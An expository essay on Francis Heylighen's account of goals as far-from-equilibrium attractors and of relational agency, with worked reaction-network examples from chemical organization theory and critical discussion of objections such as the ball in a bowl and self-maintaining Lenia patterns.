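# Francis Heylighen on goal-directedness and relational agency

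## Goals as attractors, Heylighen's answer to the problem of purpose

Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to reach a particular state, or stay in it, despite obstacles. A bacterium swimming towards food shows it, as does a person who takes another street home when roadworks block the usual one. Biologists routinely describe organs and behaviour in these terms, but reconciling such descriptions with ordinary physical causation is an old problem in the philosophy of science.

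Francis Heylighen, born in 1960, is a Belgian cyberneticist, someone who studies control and regulation in machines, organisms and societies. He is the research director of the Center Leo Apostel at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. In his online biography, *Francis Heylighen*, he says he mainly studies the origin and evolution of complex, especially intelligent, organization, and he treats interactions, rather than particles or things, as the building blocks of reality. He argues that a goal is a state or pattern to which a system returns after something disturbs it, and that a system can have one without a mind, a maker or any influence from the future.

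### The problem of purpose

Physics explains an event by earlier causes, but a goal is reached only after the behaviour that leads to it, and sometimes never. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) describe this apparent paradox in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*. Bacteria, people and organizations reach the same end from many different starting points, so the end, rather than the starting point, appears to determine what they do, even though it does not exist while they are acting.

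In *Goal-directedness*, a 1990s encyclopedia entry on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn mention two older doctrines that accept the paradox. Teleology holds that future purposes determine natural processes, and vitalism adds a nonmaterial vital force that animates living things. Both make life an exception to physics. The alternative is to treat all talk of goals as a figure of speech, which is hard to keep up in practice. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from the Center Leo Apostel, the research centre that Heylighen directs, gives the example of macrophages, immune cells that hunt down invaders, whose behaviour nobody can usefully describe without mentioning what the cells are for.

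A third answer dates from 1943, when the journal *Philosophy of Science* published Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. The historian of science Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which was meant to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The predictor did not succeed, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the current state of things and some other state. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal reach the system while it is acting and restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot.

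A thermostat is the standard example. Suppose the dial is set to 21 degrees and an open window cools the room to 19. The thermostat compares the sensor's reading with the setting and turns the heater on, then turns it off once the room is back at 21. The feedback is "negative" because the correction always has the opposite sign to the deviation, so a room that is too cold gets heated. The current dial setting and sensor reading determine what the heater does next, and the room's future temperature plays no part.

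Busseniers and colleagues call this arrangement circular causality because the effect of a process (the room's temperature) becomes an input to the same process. It also works when the target moves. A heat-seeking missile continually measures the difference between its position and that of the heat source, and adjusts its course to reduce that difference.

Engineers build the goals into thermostats and missiles. Cyberneticists later extended their theory to organisms, brains and social systems, whose goals are intrinsic, meaning that they come from the system's own organization. A definition that covers both kinds of system therefore cannot start from a target that a designer stored. Heylighen takes his definition from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system moves from one state to the next.

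### Attractors and basins

Heylighen and Beigi (2018), in *Mind outside Brain*, work with a very small example. An agent, in their sense, is something that a process needs in order to happen and that the process leaves unchanged, as a catalyst is in chemistry. Their agent can perform seven actions, each turning one condition into another:

X → Y, Y → Z, U → Z, V → W, E → F, F → G, W → G

The nine letters make up the state space, the set of all conditions the system can be in. The arrows determine the system's future. From E it goes to F and then G, from V to W and then G, and from X to Y and then Z. No arrow leads out of G or Z, so they are attractors, which are states or sets of states that a system moves into and does not leave unless something disturbs it.

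An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of states from which the system ends up in that attractor. G's basin contains G, V, W, E and F, and Z's contains Z, X, Y and U. In *Attractors*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen compares these basins to river basins. Rain that falls on one side of a watershed ends up in one lake and rain on the other side ends up in another. Close to the watershed, a small fluctuation determines which lake the rain reaches.

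A perturbation pushes the system off the course it would otherwise follow. Heylighen and Beigi consider a push from G back to F and a push from E across to W. They do not discuss a push from W to Y, which has a different outcome under the same list of actions.

| Perturbation | What the agent's actions then produce | Where the system ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, starting from E | E → F → G | G |
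| From G to F | F → G | G again |
| From E to W | W → G | G, by another route |
| From W to Y | Y → Z | Z, and G is lost |

In the first three rows, the agent seems to be working to secure G. Heylighen and Beigi therefore call G a goal, a state that the agent "desires" and defends. They say explicitly that they are applying the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

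The last row shows a disturbance after which the system does not return to G. The push from W to Y is a single jump, like the push from E to W, but it crosses the boundary between the basins. The rules that used to restore G now carry the system to Z, and they will also restore Z after a small disturbance. Nothing in the list of actions ranks G above Z. An observer who had watched the system return to G many times would say that it had failed, which is a fair description of its history, but the system's dynamics do not mark the change as a failure.

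An attractor can also include more than one state. The pendulum of a spring-driven clock settles into the same regular swing whatever position it starts from, so its attractor is the whole cycle. In their encyclopedia entry, Heylighen and Joslyn likewise allow a goal to be a range of acceptable states, such as a human body temperature between roughly 35 and 40 degrees. So when Heylighen identifies goals with attractors, he includes staying within limits and keeping up a rhythm as well as reaching a final state.

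### The 2023 definition and five marks of a goal

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2023), Heylighen added a condition to the picture of attractors and basins by defining a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system. A far-from-equilibrium state lasts only as long as energy or material keeps coming in, as with a living cell. Because a goal is an attractor, the system automatically compensates for perturbations that push it off course, provided they leave it in the same basin.

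Later readers have taken the definition in slightly different ways. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, a simulation study of self-maintaining patterns, read it as a matter of degree: a system is goal-directed to the extent that perturbations fail to push it out of its basin. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, summarize it as "attractor-like compensation of perturbations" and treat it as an account of goal-directedness only, reserving the word "agency" for something more demanding. (Carlos Gershenson took his doctorate with Heylighen.)

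The case for the definition is that it explains features earlier writers had used separately to recognize goal-directed behaviour. Heylighen lists five: equifinality, plasticity, persistence, concerted action and negative feedback. Readers can use the nine-state example to check how well each feature follows from the definition.

Equifinality means reaching the same end from different starting points, which is nearly the definition of a basin. For example, V, W, E and F all lead to G.

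Plasticity is the ability to reach the same end by different routes. The agent that starts at E normally reaches G through F, but if something pushes it to W, it reaches G from there. Busseniers and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a leaf with a sailing boat. A leaf goes wherever the wind carries it, but a boat can zigzag to a harbour that lies upwind. If the wind changes, the boat can take a different zigzag to the same harbour. In a state space, these zigzags are different paths through one basin.

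Persistence means continuing towards a goal after an interruption. The biologist E. S. Russell had already listed it as a mark of goal-directed activity, writing that action usually continues if the goal is not reached. The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* reproduces his list. In the example, a system knocked from G to F returns to G every time, because the arrow from F is always there. Russell's list also says that action ceases once the goal is reached, as when a hungry animal eats until it is full. This fits the example, where the agent has nothing left to do at G. It fits Heylighen's 2023 definition much less well, because a far-from-equilibrium state decays unless the activity that sustains it continues, and so an animal's cells must keep working to stay alive.

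Concerted action is different parts working together towards one end. When a mammal gets cold, the blood vessels in its skin narrow and its muscles shiver, and both changes bring its temperature back up. A point in a state space describes all the parts of a system at once, so a return to the attractor is a joint movement of all of them. This is the least convincing of the five derivations if it relies on the attractor alone. Two thermostats in unconnected houses make up a system with a joint attractor, 21 degrees in both, but they do not act in concert. The parts also have to influence one another. Busseniers and colleagues make working together a separate requirement for goal-directedness, in addition to reaching the same result under varied circumstances.

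Heylighen also uses attractors to explain negative feedback, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had treated as the mechanism that made purpose possible. Suppose a system has a single quantity x that changes at a rate f(x) and can rest at the value x*, so that f(x*) = 0. The point x* attracts nearby states if f is positive just below it and negative just above it, so that x rises when it is too low and falls when it is too high. This is negative feedback, though the equation contains no sensor or stored target. In the simplest case the rate is −k(x − x*), with k a positive constant, and a deviation d shrinks to d·e^(−kt) after time t. If k is 0.5 per hour, a room that is 2 degrees too cold will be about 0.7 degrees too cold two hours later.

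Natural systems can have feedback of this kind without any part that resembles a dial. When predators multiply, prey becomes scarce, and the scarcity then reduces the number of predators. Busseniers and colleagues cite this as negative feedback that arises easily in nature. They say the main weakness of negative feedback is that it responds only after a disturbance has had an effect. Two other mechanisms avoid this weakness, buffering, which absorbs fluctuations with accumulated reserves, and feedforward control, which acts before the disturbance takes effect.

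### Why the future does no work

Heylighen maintains that goal-directedness presupposes no backward causation, vital force, intelligent design or conscious intention. Backward causation is the easiest to rule out, because every arrow in the example runs from a present state to the next one. "G" names the state the arrows lead to, and that state has no effect before the system reaches it. The system that was pushed to Y from W, on its way to G, never reached G, so its arrival there cannot have caused its earlier movement. Yet it was as much directed at G as a system that arrives.

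The definition doesn't require a vital force either, because the arrows stand for ordinary processes. Heylighen and Beigi use the same notation for the decay of a neutron, the burning of methane, a thermostat switching on the heating and a person greeting a friend. Nor does the definition require a designer, since it doesn't specify where an attractor came from. An engineer gave the thermostat its attractor, but Heylighen argues that those of the first living things could have arisen without one, because sufficiently resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of reactions.

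A goal defined as an attractor does not require conscious intention, because a basin of attraction depends on how states follow one another, whether or not the system represents its goal. The point is older than Heylighen, and López-Díaz and Gershenson credit the cyberneticists of 1943 with helping to separate goal-directed organization from conscious intention and from outside designers. The Center Leo Apostel goes much further, holding that a living system needs neither a nervous system nor an internal representation of its goals, and that consciousness probably grew out of goal-directedness. The claim about consciousness is a hypothesis about evolution, and the definition of a goal does not depend on it.

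Heylighen and Beigi also make a more mathematical argument. A physicist can rewrite a causal law, which derives each state from the one before, as an optimization principle, which picks out the path that minimizes or maximizes some quantity. For example, we can say that gravity pulls a stone to the floor or that the stone "tries" to minimize its potential energy. Since force is the derivative of potential energy, the two descriptions agree exactly. Purposive and causal language would then be translations of each other, and the supposed conflict between them would disappear.

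But if the argument shows that purposes are compatible with physics, it does so by attributing purposes even to stones.

### The ball in the bowl

If someone nudges a ball up the side of a bowl, it rolls back and friction brings it to rest at the bottom. The bottom is an attractor and the bowl is its basin. The ball gets there from any starting point on the sides (equifinality), by many different paths (plasticity), and goes back after every nudge (persistence), and the further up it is, the further it has to come down (negative feedback). Yet hardly anyone would say that the ball has a goal. The philosopher Mark Bedau opens *Goal-directed systems and the good* with the same difficulty. Everyone can tell a woodpecker hunting for grubs from a pendulum returning to rest, and an account of goals in terms of systems has to explain the difference.

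Heylighen's far-from-equilibrium condition is meant to exclude such cases. In a passage that Cool and colleagues quote, he writes that the ball does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". This is only an appeal to intuition, but Heylighen and Joslyn had long before drawn a physical distinction that supports it. A stable system returns to its equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed system has to intervene actively to reach and hold its goal, which would otherwise not be an equilibrium.

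Cutting off the energy supply shows whether a system is at equilibrium or needs energy to stay at its attractor. A ball at the bottom of a bowl stays where it is. A room kept at 21 degrees in winter cools to the outside temperature once the boiler is off, and a cell without nutrients falls apart. A pendulum hanging still is at equilibrium, but a clock's pendulum keeps swinging only while the spring drives it. The clock therefore passes the energy test even though it isn't alive, because the test depends only on what sustains the attractor.

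Heylighen has not always attributed goals to the same kinds of system. In 2018, he and Beigi were willing to say that a ball rolling down a hill desires to be at the bottom. They argued that on a slope full of stones, gullies and weeds, this assumption predicts where the ball will end up, even though nobody could calculate every bounce. The earlier view is compatible with the 2023 definition only if treating the ball as if it had a goal can help predict its behavior even when it lacks a goal in the stricter sense. Cool and colleagues reject the stricter sense because their simulated patterns meet many of the classic criteria despite having virtually no energy supply.

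Being far from equilibrium is not enough to make a system goal-directed either. A liquid heated from below can organize itself into convection cells, circular currents that last as long as the heating does. Researchers at the Center Leo Apostel count these cells as self-maintaining but not as effectively goal-directed, since a small drop in the temperature difference across the liquid may be enough to destroy them. The cells lack resilience, the capacity to survive a wide range of perturbations. In attractor terms, resilience requires a large basin, but the researchers do not yet know how large.

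## Relational agency and how goals arise from networks of reactions

If goals are attractors, Heylighen has to explain where attractors come from when no engineer has built them. He and Beigi start from an action ontology, the view that the world consists basically of actions or reactions, and that things and states are defined in terms of these. They reject the picture, which they associate with Newton, of inert objects moving along fixed paths. They think it leaves no room for agency, and that this is why people keep treating the mind as something separate from matter.

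### Reactions, agents and challenges

A reaction is any elementary process that turns one set of conditions into another. The simplest form is X → Y. In a + b → c + d, a and b must both be present to produce c and d. The arrow can stand for a cause and its effect, or for a rule, "if X, then Y". It does not imply certainty, since X → Y and X → Z may both be possible, and then either may follow. The states X and Y need not be static things, because Heylighen and Beigi define a state by the reactions that can happen in it, much as quantum physicists define a property by the observation that would reveal it.

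An agent is needed for a reaction but not used up by it, so it appears on both sides of the arrow. One of their examples is dog + meat → dog + meat eaten, where the dog is the agent. The general form is A + X → A + Y, which one can also write as A: X → Y. This is a condition-action rule, meaning that in condition X, agent A brings about Y. The seven actions in the nine-state example were a list of such rules for one agent. Whether the agent stays unchanged depends on how finely one describes it, since a dog that has just eaten is less hungry.

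The mental vocabulary comes from the intentional stance. An agent senses the conditions it reacts to, believes in a rudimentary way that they hold, and desires the attractor its rules lead to. A challenge is an outside disturbance that the agent does not control but may be able to handle by changing course, such as roadworks on the way home. Heylighen and Beigi illustrate the stance with John, who wants to see a football match and believes the bus is the best way to the stadium. We can predict that he will board the bus even if we know a closed road will stop it getting there, because the prediction depends on what he believes about the road.

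Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior in this way. Heylighen and Beigi apply the stance to every agent, down to elementary particles, because they argue that no formal criterion separates the systems that warrant it from the rest. For an agent with a single rule, though, mental terms don't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the arrow. They are much more useful for John, whose movements nobody could work out from physics.

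### The case against independent objects

Heylighen applied this ontology to evolution in *Relational agency*, his chapter in Corning, Kauffman and colleagues' *Evolution 'On Purpose'* (2023), a volume about how organisms' internal purposiveness influences evolutionary history. He argues against the view that the world consists of independent, static units, such as genes, that exist before they interact. He lists several proposed extensions of neo-Darwinist theory, including symbiogenesis (new kinds of organism arising when old ones merge) and niche construction (organisms altering the environment that selects them). Because these proposals all focus on agents, networks and processes, he concludes that a new evolutionary synthesis needs an ontology that does the same.

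I don't think that conclusion follows from the list alone, because a biologist can study networks of genes and still regard genes as things. The chapter's examples (self-contained ecosystems, genes and cells) support it better.

 

In reaction notation, a gene is an agent because a cell's machinery reads it to make a protein and leaves it unchanged. But other genes supplied the instructions for that machinery, and the cell's metabolism supplies the raw material. The gene is therefore an agent only within a network that keeps producing what this reaction needs.

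In *Relational Agency and the New Paradigm for Prosocial Organization* (2026), a commentary on an essay by the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, Heylighen describes agency as "a relational achievement that arises through sustained interaction" with other agents and the environment. Something is an agent because of how it responds to conditions, and feedback from other agents continually reshapes those responses. Two agents fit together when the actions of one create conditions that the other needs.

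### Closure and self-maintenance

Heylighen uses chemical organization theory to explain when a network of such agents holds together. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio (2005) set out the theory in *Chemical organization theory*. Its "molecules" can be chemicals, animals, goods or messages, as long as they react to produce one another.

A set of components is closed if the reactions among them produce nothing outside the set. If a + b → c is possible, {a, b} is not closed, because c will appear. We can close the set by adding c, then whatever c makes possible, and so on until nothing new appears. A closed set can still lose members. Busseniers and colleagues give the example of the reactions a → b, b → c and c → b. The set {a, b, c} is closed, but no reaction produces a, so a runs out and leaves {b, c}.

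A set of components is self-maintaining if its reactions can replace everything they use up, in at least the same amounts. With 2a → b and b → a, some reaction produces each component, but each cycle turns two units of a into one, so the system shrinks. Formally, a matrix S records the net number of each component that each reaction makes, and a vector v lists how often each reaction runs. The product Sv is the net change in each component. The set is self-maintaining if there is some v in which every reaction possible within the set runs and no entry of Sv is negative. An organization is a set that is both closed and self-maintaining.

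Heylighen and Beigi's main example is a very simplified model of the Earth's ecosystem:

- plants + CO₂ + minerals → plants + O₂
- plants + animals + O₂ → animals + CO₂ + waste
- waste + bacteria → bacteria + minerals + CO₂
- plants → waste
- animals → waste
- bacteria → waste

Plants are the agent in the first reaction, are eaten in the second and are dead matter in the fourth. Being an agent is therefore a role in a particular reaction, which illustrates what Heylighen means by calling agency relational.

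Every component consumed by one reaction is produced by another. But the amounts need a small correction. Plants appear once on each side of the first reaction, so nothing replaces the plants that die. Heylighen and Beigi note beside the reaction that the plants grow, and writing "2 plants" on the right accounts for this growth. Animals and bacteria need the same change. Suppose that plant growth, bacterial growth and bacterial death each happen twice, and the other three reactions happen once.

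| Component | Made | Used up | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Animals | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bacteria | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Minerals | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| CO₂ | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| O₂ | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Waste | 5 | 2 | +3 |

The network is an organization because no component decreases in amount; the definition allows surpluses. The network recycles its materials but not its energy. That energy comes from sunlight, which is not on the list.

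Removing components shows more clearly how the network depends on its parts. Without bacteria, nothing replaces the minerals, so the plants stop growing and the animals starve. Plants and bacteria can continue without animals because they still recycle everything they use.

### What three small networks do when disturbed

A network's list of reactions determines whether it is an organization, but predicting whether it also returns to a state after a disturbance requires knowing how fast the reactions run. Busseniers and colleagues assume that each reaction's rate is proportional to the product of the amounts of its ingredients, and work through several small cases.

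In the simplest case, a single component flows in at a constant rate k1 and decays at the rate k2·a, where a is its level, so the level changes at the rate k1 − k2·a. It settles where inflow equals decay, at k1/k2. With k1 = 10 and k2 = 2, that is 5. If something pushes the level up to 8, decay rises to 16 while inflow stays at 10, so the level falls. After one unit of time, the deviation has shrunk from 3 to about 0.4. If k1 doubles to 20, the level moves to 10 and returns there after each push.

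The exchange model consists of a → b and b → a. The reactions never change the total amount, and the system settles where they run equally fast, at b/a = k1/k2. Suppose k1 = 2 and k2 = 1, with 3 units of a and 6 of b. If someone adds 3 units of a, the system settles at 4 and 8. The ratio returns to 2, but the amounts do not return to 3 and 6. Busseniers and colleagues treat a stable ratio as a kind of goal. Heylighen's 2023 definition would exclude it in the ordinary chemical case, because two substances that turn into each other without an outside source of energy reach equilibrium.

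A stable ratio can still fix the level of another component. Busseniers and colleagues add a component x, which b produces and a removes. In these reactions, a and b act as agents and remain unchanged. The level of x then depends on the ratio of b to a, so it returns to the same value whatever the total amount of a and b.

The catalyst model behaves very differently. Its reactions are a + c → 2a + c, in which a multiplies with the help of c, and a → ∅, in which a decays into nothing. The growth rate of a is (k1·c − k2)·a. With k1 = 1 and k2 = 2, the level of a is steady only if c is exactly 2. At c = 1.9, a halves about every seven units of time until it is effectively extinct, while at c = 2.1 it keeps doubling about every seven units. No reaction brings c back to 2, because the network neither makes nor consumes c.

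### Changes of state, process and structure

These cases involve different kinds of disturbance, and a system can withstand one kind but not another. Busseniers and colleagues distinguish three types of change and apply them to perturbations, a system's own actions and its goals.

| What changes | As a perturbation | As an action | As a goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State: the amounts of the components | A push raises or lowers an amount | The reactions move the amounts | An end state |
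| Process: how the reactions run | A rise in outside temperature alters the rates | A signal speeds up or inhibits a reaction | A pattern of behaviour, such as a stable ratio |
| Structure: which components and reactions exist | A new species invades an ecosystem | The system learns a new behaviour | A lasting form of organization |

In the inflow model, the push from 5 to 8 is a change of state, and the level recovers from it. Doubling k1 is a change of process, which moves the attractor, so the level no longer returns to 5. Setting k1 to zero is a change of structure, which removes a reaction, and a disappears. The attractor definition is easiest to apply to changes of state, because they leave the reactions and their rates unchanged. After a change of process or structure, an observer has to decide whether the system has lost its goal, acquired a new one or kept a more general one, such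 as holding some steady level.

A structural change can also make a system more resilient. Busseniers and colleagues change the exchange model by adding a steady supply of a and a reaction that removes a. The amounts at which a and b settle then no longer depend on the total. If supply and removal balance at 3 units of a, the system returns to 3 units of a and 6 of b after someone adds more.

### Organizations that are not attractors

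Heylighen and Beigi write that an organization is an attractor and that its survival and growth are therefore its implicit goal. In *Modeling Autopoiesis and Cognition with Reaction Networks* (2022), Heylighen and Busseniers also call organizations attractors. They infer that organizations tend to form by themselves, and offer this as a model for the origin of life.

The catalyst model is a counterexample because the set {a, c} is an organization but does not return to any steady level of a. The set is closed, since its reactions produce nothing outside it, and self-maintaining, since running each reaction once makes one unit of a and loses one. Even with c at exactly 2, if a is raised from 5 units to 6, it stays at 6. If c then falls slightly, a disappears altogether.

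The theorem that Busseniers and colleagues cite supports only the reverse claim. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio proved that whenever a reaction system is at a fixed point, where no component's amount is changing, the components present form an organization. If the reactions were producing a missing component, its amount would be rising, so the set must be closed. The set can also maintain itself, because no component's amount is falling at the current reaction rates. The theorem does not imply that every organization has a fixed point, or that a fixed point attracts nearby states.

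Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio say that some organizations are unstable. Self-maintenance requires that some combination of reaction rates would keep every component going, but the system may never run at those rates. In their example, a and b each multiply up to a limit, and a also destroys b. All four sets, {a, b}, {a}, {b} and the empty set, are organizations. If a small amount of a enters a system that contains only b, it spreads until b is gone, so the system moves from {b} through {a, b} to {a}.

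More recent work has kept this distinction. Peter and Ibrahim's (2026) review of the field, *Chemical Organization Theory*, describes organizations as sets whose structure makes them candidates for persistence. They cite a proof that an attractor lies within a single organization if none of its components approaches zero. They also simulate HIV infection, starting from an organization of healthy and infected cells with no immune response. Adding immune precursor cells moves the system into a larger organization with an active response, but at the rates they chose, the immune cells die away and the system returns to where it began. Both sets are organizations, but the list of reactions alone doesn't determine which one lasts.

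Heylighen's claim is easier to defend if it is about where a changing network ends up. Reactions keep adding components until the set is closed, and then components that nothing replaces drop out, so what remains will usually be an organization. But a goal also requires the system to return to that organization after a disturbance, which doesn't follow. Busseniers and colleagues acknowledge that chemical organization theory does not establish whether an organization survives even a small perturbation.

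The two 2022 papers address this by also requiring resilience. *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks in the origin and evolution* (Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers, 2022) describes living things as resilient organizations, whereas a flame maintains itself but is much easier to put out. Along with feedback and reserves, it mentions degeneracy, the ability to make the same resource by different pathways, so that losing one pathway is not fatal.

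Busseniers and colleagues also hypothesize that resilience is common wherever the components of an organization influence one another. The catalyst model doesn't contradict this, since a has no effect on c, but even mutual influence doesn't guarantee resilience. Suppose a and b help each other multiply, so that a grows at the rate a(b − 2) and b at the rate b(a − 2). Both stay constant at 2, but they die out if both fall to 1.9 and grow without limit if both rise to 2.1. The hypothesis therefore needs a further condition. For instance, a limited food supply could stop the growth and create a higher level to which the pair returns after small disturbances.

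### From network to agent

Heylighen and Beigi treat an organization that withstands disturbances as an agent in its own right. Seen from outside, a cell that responds to condition X with Y fits the same formula as a simple catalyst, A + X → A + Y. The formula requires A to remain intact after the reaction, so an organization as fragile as {a, c} would not qualify, at least for disturbances that alter c.

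A simple agent, such as a catalyst, reacts directly to whatever condition it senses. In a more complex agent, such as a cell, each incoming signal changes an internal state, which therefore carries a partial memory of earlier signals. Internal reactions process the new signal in light of that memory. This may lead to an action, or to none if the signal turns out not to matter. Heylighen and Beigi call this processing deliberation or sense-making.

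The parts of such an agent can have conflicting goals. Busseniers and colleagues suggest treating each component as having the goal of remaining present. The reactions that consume it are then perturbations, and those that produce it are actions. Producing one component often requires consuming another. Self-maintenance means that the network can satisfy all these goals together. In *Relational agency*, Heylighen treats this mutual adaptation as the fundamental mechanism of evolution: processes adjust to one another until they form a self-maintaining organization, which then adapts to other organizations in the same way.

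Heylighen extends the argument to groups in the 2026 commentary. He argues that cooperation needs neither altruism nor central control, because agents that frustrate others tend to be suppressed or isolated, while those that support others become part of networks that reinforce them. He calls an action "pro-social" if it contributes to a larger pattern that also sustains the agent, whatever the motive. His examples include the metabolism of early life, insect colonies, markets and scientific communities. On this view, someone who wants more cooperation should remove barriers to coordination and provide shared media for it, and put less effort into controlling individuals.

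The reaction models support part of this. Plants and bacteria sustain each other without concern for each other and without anything directing them. But the animals in the same model also persist, although the network could do without them, so persisting in an organization is not evidence of contributing to it. Heylighen also claims that mutually supportive interactions are more stable than antagonistic ones, but this is doubtful as a general rule. Mutual support is positive feedback, which Busseniers and colleagues describe as a source of instability, and their example of naturally stabilizing feedback is predators eating prey.

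Two organizations do not automatically form a larger one when they come together. Busseniers and colleagues point out that components of one may react with components of the other and produce something new, so the combined set may not be closed. The new reactions can lead to a richer organization than either original, but they can also consume something that one of the originals needed to survive.

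## Objections to treating an attractor as a goal

If a network reliably returns to some state after disturbances, a critic can accept the mathematics and still deny that the state is a goal.

### Does a rolling ball have a goal?

Heylighen has given different answers about whether a ball rolling downhill has a goal. In 2018, Heylighen and Beigi used a ball's supposed desire to be at the bottom of a hill to predict where it would go. In 2021, Busseniers and colleagues, including Heylighen, used a ball coming to rest in a pit as an example of what a goal is not. In 2023, Heylighen built that exclusion into his definition. The encyclopedia entry he wrote with Joslyn long before 2018 already excluded systems that return to equilibrium without doing work, so he didn't simply change his mind after 2018.

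Heylighen and Beigi's 2018 position relies partly on the equivalence between causal laws and optimization. For example, the falling stone can be said to "try" to minimize its potential energy. Their other examples are the principle of least action, which determines a body's path by comparing a quantity called action across possible paths, and the second law of thermodynamics, which they read as the maximization of entropy. They cite a proof that the equivalence holds for dynamical systems in general. Since we expect a rational agent to optimize, they conclude that the intentional description is as legitimate as the causal one.

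The equivalence covers far too much. A puck sliding on frictionless ice obeys the principle of least action just as the stone does. But if someone knocks it sideways, it continues along the new line and never returns to the old one. It has no attractor, so it has no goal by Heylighen's own definition. We can even invent an optimization principle for any deterministic rule. If the rule takes each state x to a next state f(x), we can score a move to f(x) as 1 and any other move as 0. The system then always maximizes its score, but the score adds nothing to the rule. Optimization therefore can't be what turns an attractor into a goal.

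Heylighen and Beigi's argument from prediction is better, since nobody can calculate every bounce and the ball will probably end up low. But this prediction is based on the shape of the hill and on friction. If the ball stops in a gully halfway down, someone who knew only that it "wanted" to reach the bottom would have predicted wrongly.

The two positions may be compatible, because a ball can be worth treating as if it had a goal without having one. The philosopher Samir Okasha asks whether statements that attribute goals to organisms report objective facts, express a bias or serve as useful heuristics. The 2018 chapter fits the heuristic reading fairly well. In it, Heylighen and Beigi say they care less about whether stones have mental properties than about whether treating them that way improves understanding and prediction. The 2023 definition gives a physical condition that a system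 either meets or doesn't, regardless of how useful an observer finds the description.

Parts of the 2018 chapter conflict with this reading, though. Heylighen and Beigi assume that mind is "a ubiquitous property of all minimally active matter", which is more than a heuristic. They are also inconsistent, calling inert matter "insensitive" to its situation and later writing that a stone "feels" gravity. They extend the intentional stance to everything, arguing that no formal criterion limits it, but the 2023 definition supplies such a criterion for goals.

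The later position is more useful. Bedau explains that if we count pendulums and marbles in bowls as goal-directed, almost every process qualifies and the term no longer distinguishes anything. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who defended a systems account of goals, conceded the same point.

### Patterns without an energy supply

The energy condition excludes the ball, but Cool and colleagues argue that it excludes too much. Their evidence comes from Lenia, a computer simulation in which compact patterns travel across a grid while holding their shape. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, the program takes a weighted average of each cell's neighbors, feeds the result into a fixed growth function, and uses the output to raise or lower the cell's value. The rule is the same for every cell and contains no instruction to preserve a shape.

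The researchers hid regions of the grid from this averaging. The program leaves the hidden cells out and rescales what remains, because setting them to zero would itself have provided information. For example, if 30% of the weight around a cell falls in a hidden region and the visible cells contribute 0.21, the program uses 0.21/0.7, or 0.3. The visible surroundings therefore count for more, which can disrupt the process that maintains the pattern.

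Cool and colleagues tested four patterns in ten environments with hidden regions of various shapes. They started each pattern at the centre, facing each of 360 directions in turn, and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from the hidden regions, a behaviour the researchers call agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown:

- O2u lasted longest on average. It moved in a straight line until its cells' neighbourhoods began to overlap a hidden region, and then veered away from that side.
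- K6s often slid along the edge of a region.
- K4s also skirted edges, and sometimes collapsed into a pulsating shape before setting off in the opposite direction.
- S1s, the exception, usually broke down on contact.

To find out why, they placed a hidden patch, three cells by three, at each active point of each pattern. They then measured the distance between the pattern's form and its normal form by sorting the cell values of each and averaging the differences between the two sorted lists. This measure ignores position and direction. They counted a pattern as recovered if its average distance over five successive steps fell within its natural variation.

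A patch on the right flank made a pattern turn left, and a patch on the left flank made it turn right. Large turns happened only during recoveries that badly distorted the pattern, and the spots where a patch caused them lay next to spots where a patch prevented recovery. In S1s, a patch was lethal at most spots along the front, which left almost none where a patch could make it turn.

The explanation uses the same concepts as Heylighen's theory. Because Lenia's rule is the same in every direction, a pattern heading north is as stable as the same pattern heading east. The attractor is therefore a family of states that differ in position and heading. A disturbed pattern returns to the family, though not necessarily to the same member. Cool and colleagues call this partial equifinality because the patterns recover their form but not their heading.

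On the attractor definition, a pattern could have the goal of keeping its form (if we drop the energy condition), but its heading could not be a goal. Avoiding hidden regions seems to be a by-product of recovery. Cool and colleagues suggest only that the goal is "perhaps" to persist, and say that turning away from a region rather than towards it is a property that could have been otherwise. "Fear of the unknown" is a generous name, because hidden regions deform the patterns, so the turning looks at least as much like a response to damage as to missing information. The researchers compare it with damage avoidance in amoebae.

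The study is limited to four patterns and one kind of disturbance at one scale. Cool and colleagues note that Randall Beer earlier classified all 2²⁴ disturbances, nearly 17 million, of a small moving pattern in the Game of Life, a simpler simulation whose cells are only on or off. Lenia's continuous values make a complete list impractical, so the hidden patches show only part of each basin.

Cool and colleagues' objection to Heylighen doesn't depend on a complete map, however. Lenia has no explicit energy variable, so the far-from-equilibrium condition excludes its patterns no matter how they behave. They would prefer a single scale that includes the ball in the bowl and ranks systems by the complexity of their attractors and basins.

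A scale of goal-directedness partly answers Nagel's worry, because a ball and a woodpecker can sit at different points on it. But complexity is a doubtful measure of goal-directedness. Bedau imagines hanging a pendulum from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature. He then hangs one from a balloon, and puts a magnet under another so that two independent forces pull it back. Finally, he makes the temperature depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The dynamics get more complicated each time, but the pendulum doesn't become any more goal-directed. A measure of goal-directedness would have to track the right kind of complexity, and Cool and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of a basin is enough for that.

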